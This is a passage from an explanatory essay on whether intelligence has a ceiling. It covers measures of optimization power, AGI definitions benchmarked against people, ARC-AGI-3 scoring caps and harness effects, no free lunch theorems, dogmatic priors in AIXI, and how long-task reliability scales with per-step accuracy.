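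This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "most entropy removable without observing" refers to the most favorable starting situation, not the actual one. In that situation, the agent guesses the code correctly and can then remove all 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the switches, so the theorem allows up to 1,010 bits here. The theorem sets a strict limit for the coins, where no starting situation lets a robot gain anything without looking, but it hardly limits an agent that can learn a password.

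### The dispute over "efficient"

Most of the agent's power over the switches comes from whoever connected them to the panel. Money and political office can work the same way. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how its measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that real-world power depends more on the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than on clever scheming. A president who orders a bridge may bring about a very unlikely arrangement of steel without knowing how to build one.

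Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits of optimization an agent achieves in a single domain. "Cross-domain" excludes a program that can only play chess, and "efficient" means dividing optimization power by the resources used. He didn't want natural selection to seem as intelligent as people merely because it had billions of years to work. He thinks human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have produced something far superior to biology.

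Dividing optimization power by resources gives a ratio, which can stay the same while optimization power grows, as with learning efficiency. On a single lock, no agent that asks questions can average more than one bit per question. With the control panel, ten questions produce 1,000 bits, and connecting more switches would increase the ratio. So the ratio has no general ceiling either, unless the definition also restricts what the agent can control.

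Hanson answered that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He suggested using a *production function* from economics, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs and features. It would show how much output changes when one input increases and the others stay the same.

Yudkowsky conceded that the ratio is naive, giving the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed. Random search shows how large the difference could be. A program that tries one random candidate per operation and keeps the best reaches about 40 bits after a trillion operations. The next trillion adds only about one more bit, and reaching 80 takes about a trillion times as many operations as reaching 40. After only a million operations, the same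 program has about 20 bits, so its ratio is about half a million times as high as after a trillion. Dividing by resources thus penalizes a program for continuing to search, although its method hasn't changed.

A production function would record all of this, but Yudkowsky doubted that it could measure a whole mind. The inputs and outputs of thinking are hard to add up, since a second copy of an idea adds little to the first. Market prices don't solve this, because working out what things are worth also takes intelligence. If a mind would trade two processors for one unit of memory, an observer can't easily tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind uses its processors badly.

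He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Such an ordering has no score that could rise forever, but it can still have a top. An agent is at the top for a given amount of resources if no other agent would achieve more with them.

A simpler objection to "efficient" is that people ordinarily use "intelligence" for what a mind can do, not for what it does per unit of input. If a supercomputer solves problems that a phone can't, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent even if it uses a million times as much electricity. And an agent doesn't become less intelligent when it gets more resources than it needs. On this view, the total number of bits matters, and its ceiling rises with the size of the world.

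One participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* argued that the original measure already accounts for resources such as computing time and memory. If an agent spends so long calculating that it misses its chance to act, the outcome will rank low. Dividing by the time spent would then count that time twice.

### Baselines, outcomes and rankings

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* generalizes the formula by replacing the share of outcomes with a *default probability*, the probability of an outcome at least as good if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The ceiling is −log₂ of the default probability of the best outcome, so it depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is to enter a random code, opening the lock is worth 10 bits. If the default is that nobody touches the lock, it never opens, so opening it is worth infinitely many bits.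 If the owner leaves the lock open half the time, having it open is worth only 1 bit.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that the score may largely measure the agent's surroundings. If the default probability of getting a taco is ¼ in Berkeley and one in a million in a desert, getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The reader thinks finding the correct default is essentially the whole problem, because it requires knowing how hard each outcome is to achieve, which the measure was supposed to determine.

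Counting outcomes instead of assigning probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If we describe the outcomes only as "open" and "shut", opening the lock is worth 1 bit. If we count each code as an outcome, it is worth 10 bits. If each wrong code sets off an alarm in one of 100 tones, and we count each tone separately, there are 102,301 outcomes and opening the lock is worth 16.6 bits. The agent does the same thing in all three cases, and only the description of failure differs.

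The measure also doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes is worth 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers several ways to include the size of these differences but finds none satisfactory. One of them, based on work by the AI researcher John Wentworth, converts utilities into bits. But if all the utilities are multiplied by ten, so are the bits, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed. This brings back the problem of units that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

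An observer may not know how a system ranks outcomes, and anything can seem to be a powerful optimizer under the right ranking. Suppose a coin lands in some irregular sequence of heads and tails over 30 flips. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Specifying the irregular sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description. "All heads" is a much shorter goal, and 30 heads in a row would be good evidence that someone wanted them, though a coin with heads on both sides would also explain them.

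## Definitions that use human ability as the measure

Many people who build or test AI compare machines with people, which avoids having to choose a prior or a default outcome. The usual reason, given in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Psychologists have also spent more than a century developing and analyzing tests for people. But a scale that ends at the human level has a ceiling even if intelligence has no upper limit.

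### An educated adult as 100 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. As of August 2026, their project page listed no newer model.

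The definition allows an AI to exceed the adult, but doing so does not raise its score. GPT-5 already had the full 10 percent for mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its later model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, but this would not increase a mathematics score that was already full. A successor to GPT-5 can raise the total only in areas where GPT-5 fell short of the adult, most of all long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

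How close a system seems to the ceiling depends on how its ten ability scores are combined. *Coherence based measure of AGI* uses the same scores but penalizes unevenness, which puts GPT-5 at about 24 percent. Multiplying the scores would give GPT-5 zero, because it has a memory score of zero. The ceiling is the same in each case, since a system reaches 100 percent only with full marks for all ten abilities.

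### Percentiles and IQ

Morris and colleagues (2023) describe levels of AGI in terms of performance percentiles. A system's percentile is the percentage of people it outperforms, so it can't exceed 100. If two chess programs both beat every person, they both outperform 100 percent of people, even if one beats the other in every game.

IQ is also a rank, although it looks more like a quantity. Test makers convert a person's rank among people of the same age into a number, so that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

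| How rare a score at least this high is | IQ |
|---|---|
| 1 person in 2 | 100 |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 146 |
| 1 person in a million | 171 |
| 1 person in 8 billion | 195 |

The highest-ranking person alive would therefore have an IQ of about 195. No test can measure this, because its makers would have to test almost everyone. The number also depends on how many people there are. In a population of 16 billion, the top IQ would be 1 to 2 points higher, even if nobody were any cleverer.

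An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. On the same curve, the chance of a person scoring that high would be one in a number with more than 94,000 digits, so the score has no meaning as a rank among people. Chollet is right to reject talk of an AI with such an IQ. But the scale has a limit because there are only eight billion people to rank, and that isn't evidence that a mind can't be far more capable than all of them.

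A test of how closely a machine resembles people can even penalize ability. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports an experiment in which people talked to another person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes, and took the AI for the person 73 percent of the time. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the AI about half the time, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people did, but this doesn't make it more intelligent than they are. A machine that instantly multiplied ten-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't a person, so it would have to hide this skill to do well.

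### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3, a test based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as learning efficiency, measures how quickly a system learns unfamiliar games. The games have several levels and no instructions, so players must experiment to find out what their actions do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, the human standard comes from ten members of the public who try each game for the first time. The baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if there are two.

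If a system completes the level in *a* actions, its score for that level is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays these games, gives this as the official scorer's formula. The equation in ARC Prize's paper differs by squaring the 1.15, but that paper's text also gives the maximum for a level as 115 percent.

Suppose the baseline is 100 actions. A system that takes 200 actions scores 25 percent, and one that takes 500 scores 4 percent. ARC Prize stops the run at 500 actions to save money. A system that takes 93 actions scores the maximum of 115 percent, and finishing in 50 or 20 would not raise its score. Only actions that affect the game count, so a system can think for any length of time before each one without lowering its score.

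A second cap removes most of the remaining credit for beating people. A game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted toward later levels, and it can't exceed 100 percent even if the system completes every level. An extra 15 percent on one level can therefore only make up for a weaker result on another. In a game with five levels, for example, a system that scores 115 percent on the first four can take almost 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100 percent for the game. The final score is the average over all games, so it can't exceed 100 percent either.

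ARC Prize caps the credit for each level so that one odd result can't dominate the average. If people need 20 actions and an AI uses a flaw in the game to win in two, the uncapped formula would give it 10,000 percent. But with the cap, a system that found a flaw gets the same credit as one that learned the rules five times as fast as people.

The games would limit the score even without a cap, because nobody can win in fewer actions than the shortest winning sequence. A player who has to discover the rules will usually need more. ARC Prize estimates the shortest sequence for each game and compares it with people's best first attempts to see how many actions exploration adds. If people take 20 actions on a level that requires at least eight, the uncapped score can't exceed (20/8)², or 625 percent.

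### From half a percent to a full score

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. By July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 percent for the model of that name. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The two results come from different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model retains between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

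These features matter more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, with reasoning effort set to "none", still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The article also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

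In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The best score had risen from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months. The scale makes such a rise look more final than it is. A system that cuts its actions from four times the human number to the human number raises its score from about 6 percent to 100 percent, but cutting them by another factor of four does not raise it further.

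In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. On a level with that saving, (*h*/*a*)² is about 4.3, but the scorer counts only 1.15. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions, to distinguish systems with the same score but different efficiency.

### What a full score would show

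ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's full score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of this ability for one family of games, because it learned them in about as few actions as a typical person who succeeded, or fewer. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have predictable rules and definite goals, while much of the real world is open-ended.

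A system can also get full marks without learning anything during the test. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. Official scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private, which rules out that method. Developers could still train a model on huge numbers of similar games, so it would have less to learn when it saw the private ones.

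ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the first two versions of the test. These used grids of colored squares, which models receive as numbers. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions didn't explain which number stood for which color. Its training data probably included many such puzzles. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

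### Twelve questions for the lock

Suppose people take 12 questions to find the code for the lock with 1,024 possible codes. A machine's score is 12 divided by the number of questions it takes, capped at 100 percent. A machine that takes 15 questions scores 80 percent. Machines that take 12, 11 and 10 questions all score 100 percent, although only the one that takes 10 has reached the limit for this lock. Without the cap, they would score 100, 109 and 120 percent.

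The capped score also doesn't measure how close people are to the limit. If people took ten questions, which is the minimum, a machine with full marks would have done as well as any machine could. If people took 500, a machine could get full marks and still need 50 times the minimum. Telling these cases apart requires calculating the minimum from the number of possible codes.

The best defence of such scores is that they serve a different purpose, which is to show when machines will match people. ARC Prize says that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and a gap can't get smaller than zero. A clear standard is useful for this purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, which compares definitions of AGI, rates the well-educated adult highly as a standard because the comparison group is precise and the tests are well established.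 However, it criticizes the definition for not stating whether a system may rely on people to prompt it.

Capping the score for each ability at the human level can even make it more reliable to judge when machines match people. Suppose a machine is three times as good as a person at arithmetic but half as good at vision. It averages 1.75 times the human level if the two abilities have equal weight, but only 0.75 if vision has 90 percent of the weight. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the machine scores above or below the human level. If the score for each ability is capped at 1, the machine's average stays below 1 as long as vision has any weight. An average of 1 then means that a machine at least matches people at every ability that has any weight, however the weight is divided.

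### Whether people and machines belong on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to the idea of a line that runs from simple machines through people to superintelligence. Their idea of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of combining results across them into one number is arbitrary. Another equally plausible way would give a very different number.

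Using people as the standard favors what our species happens to do well. We learn languages easily, but we can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, shouldn't be the standard instead. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that far surpasses people at some tasks and makes surprising mistakes at others.

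This is also why they don't trust IQ tests for machines. Language models can already score above the human average, but this doesn't establish that the models have human-level general intelligence. In people, skill at these puzzles may go along with broader abilities, but a machine can have the skill without those abilities, just as a calculator can do sums without the other abilities that people who are good at sums usually have.

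If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, whether intelligence in general has an upper limit has no single answer, because intelligence is not a single quantity. They also argue that intelligence can't grow exponentially, as in an intelligence explosion, unless it can be ordered from less to more. Their objection matters less for ARC-AGI-3 itself, which counts actions in one kind of game, than for inferring "human-level intelligence" from its scores.

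Their objection does not apply to every comparison. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it scores higher under any weighting that gives every task a positive weight. A machine could surpass people in this way across all the tasks people do, but Leike and Hutter proved that it could not do so across all computable environments.

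## Does the limit depend on which environments are counted?

Since every agent has environments that favor it, the highest possible average score depends on which environments count and how much weight each one gets. The *no free lunch theorems* show that if every possible problem gets the same weight, all methods of learning or search have the same average score, which is therefore also the upper limit.

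### Three inputs and eight worlds

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for learning. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and is scored on the share of the remaining inputs it labels correctly. If we average this score evenly over every possible way to label the inputs, the average is the same for all learners.

Three inputs are enough to show why. If each has the label 0 or 1, there are eight possible worlds, from 000 to 111. Suppose the learner sees that the first two labels are 0 and 1. Only the worlds 010 and 011 fit, so guessing 0 for the third label is right in one and guessing 1 is right in the other. The same is true for each of the other three pairs of labels it could see, so any guessing rule is right in exactly four of the eight worlds.

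The argument works for any number of inputs and labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that with ten possible labels, every learner gets nine out of ten wrong on average. A Bayes-optimal learner still exists, but every other learner does equally well.

This includes learners that seem perverse. Researchers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*: they hide part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the hidden part. Wolpert proved that always keeping the method that predicts it worst would do equally well on average over all worlds.

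The theorem applies only to inputs whose labels the learner hasn't seen, since otherwise a learner could gain by memorizing. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If the loss is surprisal, learners can differ in their average loss, but none can beat a forecaster that learns nothing and always gives both labels a probability of ½. That forecaster loses 1 bit per label, while one that always gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9 loses about 1.7 bits on average.

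Guarantees like Hanneke's don't contradict the theorem, because they apply when the true rule belongs to a class with a limited VC dimension. The class of all labelings of *N* inputs has a VC dimension of *N*, so the number of examples the guarantees require for that class grows in proportion to *N*.

### The same result for search

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar theorem for search. There are finitely many candidates, each with one of finitely many values, and a searcher checks them one at a time. Repeated checks don't count, and performance depends only on the values found, not on running time. All search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of values to candidates, with each assignment weighted equally. If the goal is to find high values, a method that moves towards higher values does no better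 on this average than one that moves towards lower ones.

Uneven weights don't always help. Suppose an agent can't ask questions about the lock with 1,024 codes and can only try codes until one works. This problem allows only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to mark each code as right or wrong, because exactly one code is right. But every order of trying the codes takes 512.5 attempts on average.

An agent gains only if its method suits the weights, or is "aligned" with them, as Wolpert puts it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). If the owner favors birthdays, an agent that tries birthdays first will do better than average, and one that leaves them until last will do worse. Wolpert adds that he uses even weights as a tool for comparing methods and never meant to recommend them.

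### Worlds with patterns

In a 2017 essay, Chollet cited the no free lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem describes a universe unlike ours. If all sequences of coin flips are equally likely, tails is as likely as heads even after a thousand heads in a row. Lattimore and Hutter give a similar example, in which a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all sequences are equally likely misguided.

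In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of heads as (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *x* heads in *n* flips, does almost as well on that coin after a few hundred flips and can learn any other bias. A person can also recognize a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of ⅓ for heads. Solomonoff induction could learn any pattern that a short program produces.

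This generality adds little loss when there is no pattern to find. On 1,000 flips of a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses at most 10 bits more than a forecaster that always gives heads a probability of ½. On 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, Laplace's rule loses about 150 bits less than that forecaster.

A preference for simple worlds also separates the ceiling from the floor in the example with three labels. Suppose 000 and 111 have a weight of ¼ each and the other six worlds have 1/12 each. After two equal labels, which occur two thirds of the time, the third is the same with probability ¾. After two different labels, either guess is right half the time. The best learner is therefore right

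⅔ × ¾ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅔

of the time. A learner that expects the third label to differ whenever the first two match is right only ⅓ of the time. But if the worlds with the extra weight were 001 and 110, these two learners would swap scores.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that under Solomonoff's prior, some learner is right more than half the time on average. They call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

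They also show that a preference for simplicity can fail if the examples are poorly chosen. Suppose the inputs are the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and each number's label is its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight numbers sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the learner saw a random eight instead, it would very probably find the true rule.

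*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) looked for such patterns in real data. If a model predicts labels better than chance, arithmetic coding can use its predictions to compress the labels. Nearly all possible labelings can't be compressed, and on these no model that is small compared with the data can do much better than chance.

By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the real labels of standard image collections and of most of the tables of data they tried. A type of network designed for images even learned from tables about airline delays and clicks after the researchers rearranged the data into pictures. This suggests that data about very different subjects have some structure in common. But people tend to collect data in which they expect to find patterns, so these datasets may be more regular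 than the world in general.

Wolpert thinks results based on a simplicity prior are consistent with his theorem, because they assume the prior. Two universes might have produced the same observations so far and differ from tomorrow on, so scientists couldn't use past experiments to determine which one they are in. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces this problem to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739–1740 that experience gives us no reason to infer anything beyond it. The assumption that patterns will continue may be very reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem or the data.

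### A prior that punishes disobedience

Even if simpler environments count for more, the ranking of agents still depends on the reference machine, because the machine determines how complex each environment is. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can change the ranking greatly.

For any policy that a program can follow, such as always playing slot machine A, we can define an environment that stops all rewards forever the first time the agent departs from the policy. Until then, the environment behaves just as AIXI's usual mixture of environments predicts. A suitable reference machine can give this environment a very short program and therefore a large weight, say 99 percent, leaving 1 percent for the usual mixture.

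Suppose AIXI expects machine A to give 10 percent of the maximum reward at every step, while machine B would in fact give the full amount. Under this prior, trying B has a 99 percent chance of ending all rewards, so the expected reward from B is at most 1 percent of the maximum. AIXI therefore keeps playing A. While it does, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their weights never change. AIXI would stop playing A only if it came to expect almost no reward from it.

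Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It can protect any policy that a program can follow, including a terrible one, so AIXI with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the usual Legg-Hutter measure. If an evaluator uses the dogmatic prior to define the measure, the protected policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if that policy is to do nothing.

An evaluator could also lower the ceiling to 0.01 or less by giving hell, the environment without rewards, a weight of 99 percent.

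For agents that care only about a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes all scores equal. Each of its programs begins with one random bit for every step, and a 1 swaps the effects of the agent's two possible actions at that step. All combinations of swaps are equally likely, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. The highest possible score therefore equals the lowest, as with the three labels under even weights, even though this prior still gives shorter programs more weight.

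These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a convincing rule for excluding them. One attempt gives more weight to machines that other machines can easily simulate, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another accepts only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, a standard machine using short programs, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

### Why a forecaster recovers

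A bad reference machine does much less harm in prediction. The usual mixture has a weight of 1 percent in the dogmatic prior, so a forecaster that uses this prior has a total loss at most log₂ 100 (about 7) bits higher than with the usual mixture, however many predictions it makes. With the same prior, the agent at slot machine A misses 90 percent of the reward it could have had at every step.

The agent can't recover in the same way, because it sees only the results of its own actions. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring, but it may never learn what other policies would have brought.

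This can happen even when an agent's task is to predict. Suppose AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior makes it expect that departing from a certain policy will end all rewards. AIXI will follow that policy even if it gets only one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half right. It may be able to work out the next bit, but it never tests whether departing from the policy to give the correct answer would end all rewards. If it maximized only the next reward, the expected loss of later rewards would have no effect and it would predict well.

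An agent can correct a bad prior by exploring more than that prior recommends. Leike and Hutter describe an agent whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward eventually vanishes in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to take actions that its prior rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent caught in a trap can also meet this criterion easily, because the best reward still achievable there may be close to zero.

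### How general human learning is

Towell uses the no free lunch theorem to argue against Chollet's recent claim that intelligence has an optimum and that people are close to it. Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently, but only on problems like those they evolved to solve. He thinks we can consider only about seven things at once, which forces us to compress what we know into simple models. These models work well for keeping track of a small group of people or the steps in making a tool, but badly when thousands of parts interact, as in a folding protein. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein structures after decades of human effort had failed.

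The theorem by itself doesn't show that human learning is poor at any problem we face. Gains and losses must balance only over all possible worlds, and nearly all of those have no patterns. People could be close to optimal in every world that resembles ours and do poorly only in worlds that will never exist. Towell's argument therefore depends on his examples. AlphaFold shows that people can't solve every problem that a machine can, but because it learned from a huge collection of measured protein structures, it doesn't show that people make poor use of the few examples they can take in.

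A bias also does less harm if experience can correct it. In a 2017 essay, Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to control eight arms. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky allows that the part of the brain that controls movement may resemble the rule that gives heads a probability of 0.73 forever. But it may instead resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule also starts at 0.73, but on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, its estimate falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 flips and 0.08 after 10,000. People have learned to fly airplanes and walk on the Moon, which suggests that experience can correct many of our biases.

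In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then at Meta, called human intelligence highly specialized and its generality an illusion, citing how terrible people are at chess compared with machines. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

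LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true but doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow. For example, 20 yes/no facts can be combined in about a million ways, and there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign a yes or no to every combination. Nearly all of these assignments have no pattern, so no mind could do better than memorize the million or so answers.

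Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem to argue against Legg and Hutter's definition. They say that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks. But an agent can get a high Legg-Hutter score without spreading its energy evenly, because a finite number of environments carry 99 percent of the total weight.

Chess is better evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' view, because its rules are simple and it is full of patterns. They note that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is far weaker than programs that are not especially hard to write. LeCun attributes this to the brain's limited memory and slow search. If so, the example shows a limit on how well people play, but not necessarily on how efficiently they learn. It also doesn't refute Hassabis, who was talking about what a brain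 could learn with more time and memory than anyone has.

### Whether nature supplies the weights

The maximum is the highest average score that any agent can get in the chosen environments under the chosen weights. With three labels, it was ½ under even weights and ⅔ under weights that favored repetition. We could count only the actual world, since it is the only one that exists, but the top score would then go to an agent that takes the right actions from the start without learning anything, like someone who already knows the code to a lock. The measure would reward knowledge or luck rather than the ability to learn.

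Another option is to weight problems by how often they occur. Wolpert considers recording how well different methods do on a sample of real problems and using the results to predict which will do best on others. But this prediction is itself a learning problem, so his theorem applies to it too. The record is useful only if future problems resemble those in the sample, and they may not, because new problems can arise, such as flying an airplane, which nobody faced in 1800.

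Some comparisons hardly depend on the exact weights. Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 loses about 170 bits more than necessary, while Laplace's rule loses at most 10. So if there is even a 10 percent chance that the coin is fair, Laplace's rule is the better choice, even if the other rule is perfect the rest of the time.

The best possible learner is much more sensitive to the weights. If the coin is certainly one of these two kinds, a forecaster that considers only those two will do better on average than Laplace's rule on either coin. With the right weights, its expected score is the best possible. But it could never learn that a coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time.

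## Does a bounded score mean bounded capability?

Even when the environments and their weights are settled, the maximum score doesn't show how much better the top scorer is than the rest. Hutter illustrates this with a chess program. Perfect play has an intelligence *I* of 1, and the program reaches *I* = *t* at time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1. On this scale it improves steadily and never scores above 1. If we measure its intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it scores 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *t* = 0.999, and the score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1.

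Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that it would come with a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at *t* + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at *t*. But he grants that in a society of agents close to the maximum Legg-Hutter score, a tiny lead might decide which agent survives or gains power, just as a split second can decide a race.

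This could happen in a long contest. Suppose one agent has a 51 percent chance of winning each round, and whoever wins more rounds takes everything. That advantage hardly matters in a single round, but over 10,001 rounds the agent wins the contest about 98 percent of the time.

### Order, intervals and ratios

Hutter's two scales rank all programs the same way, so they are equally good as ordinal scales. But an ordinal scale can't show how much better the best possible player is than today's programs, which is usually what people want to know when they ask about a limit.

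On an *interval scale*, equal differences stand for equal amounts. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of degrees Celsius. The change from 1 to 2 degrees is the same size as the change from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1. Only a ratio scale, such as kelvins, allows comparisons like "twice as hot".

Changing the unit or the zero of an interval scale can't turn a finite bound into an infinite one. So the claim that intelligence has no bound has a definite meaning on such a scale, if someone can justify the intervals. Test scores alone don't justify them. Six right answers are 50 percent more than four, but Lewis thinks it absurd to conclude that the person with six is 50 percent better at mathematics.

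### A hundred steps without a mistake

Long tasks give a practical reason to spread out the scores near the top of a scale. If any mistake ruins a task and an agent gets each step right with independent probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. It has a 50% chance of finishing when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
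| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 693 |

Raising an agent's probability of success at each step, *p*, from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but the agent can then complete tasks about ten times as long with the same odds. When *p* is close to 1, the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps. Apart from the constant, this is Hutter's transformation, and here the transformed score measures task length.

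The length can grow without limit only if *p* can get arbitrarily close to 1. If every step has an unavoidable 1-in-1,000 risk of failure, no agent has even odds of finishing a task longer than about 693 steps.

### Whether agents' mistakes are independent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) compared a similar assumption with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success.

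On this assumption, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be 32 percent of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25 percent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People's success rate fell more slowly than the assumption predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would leave about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combine results from people of different ability.

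In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a simpler task and found that mistakes can cause more mistakes. They gave the models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, a model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but among those that answered without reasoning first, even the best had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

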